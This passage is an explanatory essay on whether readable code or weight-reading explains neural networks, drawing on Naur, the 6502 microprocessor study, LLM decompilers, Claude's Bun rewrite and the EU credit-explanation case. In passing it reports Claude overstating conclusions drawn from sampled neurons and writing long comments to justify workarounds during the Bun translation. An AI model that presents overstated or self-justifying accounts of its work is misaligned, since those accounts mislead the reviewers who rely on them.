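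Despite these errors, Claude did more than guess. One type of layer in the networks stores a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step. Claude found values near 0.729, or 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, in one network and correctly inferred that its training had stopped after about three steps. But it said it had read only the first and last layers closely and sampled the rest, and some of the claims it based on those samples were false. For example, after checking only 10 of 78 neurons, it argued that a network detected heads and ears, since the evidence was strongest at the top of the image. Across all 78, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows.

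The audit covers one model and mostly single runs. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may also be impossible for any reader. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on the game-playing network that Goworek and colleagues gave it, but an AI system had designed that network and most of its weights were zero. Ahmed also mentions Weight Oracles, a project that fine-tuned language models to read weights and let ordinary code do part of the arithmetic. The fine-tuned models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy.

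Naming a famous collection of images is a poor test of whether an AI system has understood a network, because the system could guess the answer from knowing which collections are popular. Ahmed proposes giving the system a network's weights and one specific input, and asking for the exact output scores. Knowing which collections are popular would help little with this test, which Ahmed has not yet run.

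## Whether readable code would be explanation enough

Much of the work on decompiling neural networks assumes that source code matching a network on every input would explain the network. We can test this assumption in ordinary computing, where people often already have the code or the complete design and can see how much it helps.

### The theory behind a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that code is secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is the way it is, and can see how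 best to change the program to do something new.

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and access to the original programmers. Even so, the group proposed several major changes that ignored the compiler's existing facilities and would have ruined its structure. The original programmers spotted the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

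Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He also concluded that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone. By this definition, a trained network was never alive, because no team ever had its theory.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Naur describes two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people involved, and they show that a theory is hard to pass on in writing, but not that nobody can build a new one. His own example of a theory is Newton's mechanics, which covers the motions of the planets, and Newton had no design documents to work from. People can evidently form a theory of something no person made, though they need experiments as well as reading.

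His distinction between having the code and having the theory is harder to dismiss. Anyone who knows Python can follow the rules in the sorting program that Friedman and colleagues extracted from a transformer. But the code doesn't show why the program looks for a 1 when filling some positions and a 4 when filling others, or what to change to make it sort longer lists.

### Brain science on a known chip

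Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal how a microprocessor works, which engineers already know. They chose the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches it consists of, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

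Engineers explain the chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds numbers consists of one-bit adders, each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. The neuroscience methods found a lot of structure, but not this:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
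|---|---|---|
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors whose loss stopped only one game from starting | They do simple jobs, such as adding, that belong to no particular game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five examples have no direct connection with brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
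| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, a store for results | This is true, but in Pitfall the method missed the effect in the other direction |
| Summarising all the activity in six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

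Removing a transistor is a form of ablation, and the results show how easily ablation can mislead. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The circuits are the same for every game, and only the instructions on the cartridge differ, so a researcher who looked for the cause of Donkey Kong among the few hundred remaining transistors would be misled. Ablation can mislead in a similar way when a language model's input contains instructions, because part of the reason for the model's behaviour is then in the prompt.

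Jonas and Kording point out some of the study's limits. They simulated only the start of each game, so their recordings missed much of what the chip can do. They also think that removing parts of the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single calculation. Interpretability researchers can arrange this, and can also use tests the study did not try, such as swapping activations between two inputs. The results are therefore a warning about certain kinds of evidence, and don't show that the chip's organisation was impossible to find.

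It is also unclear how far the comparison holds. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules like a chip's, and the same is true of trained networks. The methods could miss the hierarchy that engineers deliberately built into a chip, whereas a network may not have one to find.

### Names that a decompiler has to guess

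Decompilers for ordinary binaries produce source code directly, and researchers can compare the result with what the programmer wrote. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 405 studies, explains that compiling a program usually removes names, comments and much of the information about types, the kinds of value a program handles. It also turns loops and conditions into jumps. Many different source texts could have produced the same binary, so a decompiler generally can't recover the original and instead aims for readable code that behaves the same way.

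A short function in Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, shows what can go wrong. Given a whole number, it finds the two whole numbers closest together that multiply to make it. For 12 these are 4 and 3, and for 7 they are 7 and 1. The table compares the original with the output of three decompilers:

| Version | Names it uses | Result for 12 | Result for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | createDimensions, size | 4 and 3 | 7 and 1 |
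| Ghidra | FUN_00101140, iVar1, iVar2 | 4 and 3 | 7 and 1 |
| LLM4Decompile | SplitBij, i, j | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| Decaf | get_shape, area, rows, cols | 4 and 3 | 7 and 1 |

Given a compiled function that finds two numbers whose product is its input, Ghidra, a conventional decompiler, gets the behaviour right but uses meaningless names. LLM4Decompile, a language model trained to decompile, produces code that is short and pleasant to read but omits the check that the two numbers multiply to make the input. Its code works for 12 but stops at 3 and 2 for 7, so someone who tried only 12 would miss the error.

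Decaf has a language model write many candidate versions from Ghidra's output, then compiles each one. A second model picks the candidate whose machine code looks most like the original's. On one set of real functions, Decaf's code passed the tests 83.9% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier model. For the function above, Decaf's first choice works correctly, but it describes the two numbers as the columns and rows of an image, and the original source doesn't mention an image. It also stores the variable called "rows" in the field called "cols", and vice versa.

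Running the program can expose LLM4Decompile's mistake but not Decaf's invented image, because the processor never uses the names. Researchers can catch a bad name only by comparing it with the original or by knowing what the program is for. Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of 116 studies of machine-learning decompilers judged the output by comparing it with a reference, while far fewer ran it.

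A neural network has no original variable names to match. Claude read an image network's weights and labelled an output "frog" when it stood for trees, and Ahmed could correct the label only because he knew the training data. Descriptions of neurons are easier to check than variable names because researchers can test whether a description predicts when the neuron fires.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

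AI systems now write programs too large for any one person to read closely. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes one of them. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Jarred Sumner had written its first version by hand in a language called Zig. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and a steady supply of memory bugs that another language, Rust, rules out in most code. In May 2026 Sumner had up to 64 copies of Claude translate all of it into Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used a Claude model it had not yet released.)

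For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning. Bun's existing tests include more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the new code once all of them passed on every platform. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a released copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggested the translation was already running on a very large number of machines.

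Sumner asked early on how his team would maintain code that none of them had written. He decided to have Claude translate the Zig code into Rust file by file and keep its structure, even where a Rust programmer would have written something else. Anyone who understood the old code would then understand the new code. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory and changed only the text. This is probably why the project worked as well as it did for the people involved. It also means we can't learn much from the case about programs that AI systems design from scratch, where nobody has an older version in mind.

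The translation caused 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an "assert", a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that statement in every version of the program. Claude used Rust's debug_assert!, which is left out of the version that users get, so that version never added the file. A reader comparing the two passages line by line could easily have approved the change.

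Another fault came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. Bun keeps long file names in blocks, and the Zig code made each block big enough for 2,048 names. Claude wrote 64 instead, with a comment saying the value was temporary. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. The line was readable, but a reader had to know how many names real projects use to see that 64 was wrong. Naur meant this kind of knowledge when he wrote that a programmer must be able to relate the program to the world.

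Comments did not always help either. At one stage Claude wrote suspiciously long ones to justify its workarounds, and Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it.

Sumner reports that the new code "feels very similar" to the old. But he knows Bun best, and he doesn't measure how well the rest of the team understands the new code. A test could give each programmer a change to make in either the old code or the new, and compare how long they take and how much they break.

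### Checking an algorithm and explaining it

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Linear time means that doubling the number of possible links about doubles the work. According to the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

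Verifying differs from the other two jobs because the checker doesn't need to know what algorithm produced the answer, or whether one did. Suppose a road between towns A and B costs 1, between B and C costs 2, and between A and C costs 3, and someone proposes building the first two. The checker compares the omitted road, from A to C, with each road on the proposed route between those towns. It costs more than either of them, so swapping it in would save nothing. If every omitted road passes this test, the tree is the cheapest possible.

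A proof goes further, since it covers all networks at once, but a reader can confirm that each step follows without seeing why anyone would have thought of it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest routes from one point, comes with files in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A student could use the files to confirm that the stated theorems are true and still not know which step contains the main idea.

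Simplifying and clarifying are closer to what Naur had in mind. To remove a step safely, the three researchers had to know what it was for. They could then presumably answer questions about the algorithm and adapt it to other problems. Scientific American reports a similar case, in which two groups submitted papers on the same day proving the same result, and both credited an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with the core ideas.

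People can invent an algorithm, understand it, and still not know something important about it. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a spanning-tree algorithm and proved that it was as fast as any possible algorithm, up to a constant factor. But they couldn't say how fast that was, because their algorithm finds the best procedure for very small networks by exhaustive search, and nobody knew how good that procedure would be. The new result implies that their algorithm also runs in linear time, because no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor. For 24 years people could read the algorithm, follow its proof and explain each part without knowing this.

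People received these algorithms as text and mathematics, which is a much better starting point than weights. Nobody has explained how the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra produced the idea.

### The woman refused a phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered whether handing over a formula counts as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automatic assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the judgment sets out what that right includes.

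The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that CK can understand. The judges held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They also ruled that the complexity of a system is no excuse for failing to explain it. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

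A lender could give this last kind of explanation for a neural network without looking inside it. Suppose a network turns down an applicant who has lived at her address for one year. The lender reruns it with other figures and finds that it would have accepted her after three years. With this explanation, she can dispute the record of when she moved or apply again later. But she doesn't know why her time at the address affects the decision, and the network might be using it as a stand-in for her nationality.

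The word "actually" also matters, because a readable account of some other calculation is not enough. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain data about her, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the real assessment had been the opposite. The Court of Justice held that, if so, the agency must explain how the real result came about. This is much the same requirement as faithfulness in interpretability.

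An expert appointed by the Vienna court had asked for the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that someone could check whether the agency's account was true. The Court of Justice ruled that where such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, the agency must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. CK needs an explanation she can challenge, and whoever checks it needs the details, so one document would be unlikely to serve both.

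### What carries over to weights

Naur's test of making a change applies well to neural networks. If researchers understand part of a network, they should be able to alter it to do something new and predict what else will change. Bushnaq and colleagues did this on a small scale when they made a model complete emoticons as surprised faces. In a harder version, the researchers would write down the side effects they expect before making the edit, since explaining them afterwards is easy.

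His test, whether someone can say why each part is the way it is, applies less well to a trained network, because no one chose its parts for a reason. Researchers can still study how a part developed by saving copies of the network during training or by training it again without certain texts. Cammarata's neuron for "do it yourself" made little sense until he saw that it had begun by detecting the letters "iy". Such a history can explain how a part came to exist and what it helped the network predict, but it can't show that the part works as intended, because no one intended anything by it. People need an outside standard, such as the rules of arithmetic, to call one of the part's outputs a mistake.

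Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers already do this with compiled and handwritten networks. These tests are a good way to find methods that don't work, but success in them is weak evidence that a method works on trained networks.

Naur believed that only people could have the theory of a program. An AI system that could explain a network, justify its explanation and predict the effect of changes would pass all his tests, and people could then question it instead of reading the code. But they would have to check its answers against the network, because a clear answer can be wrong, as Claude's account of its own addition was.
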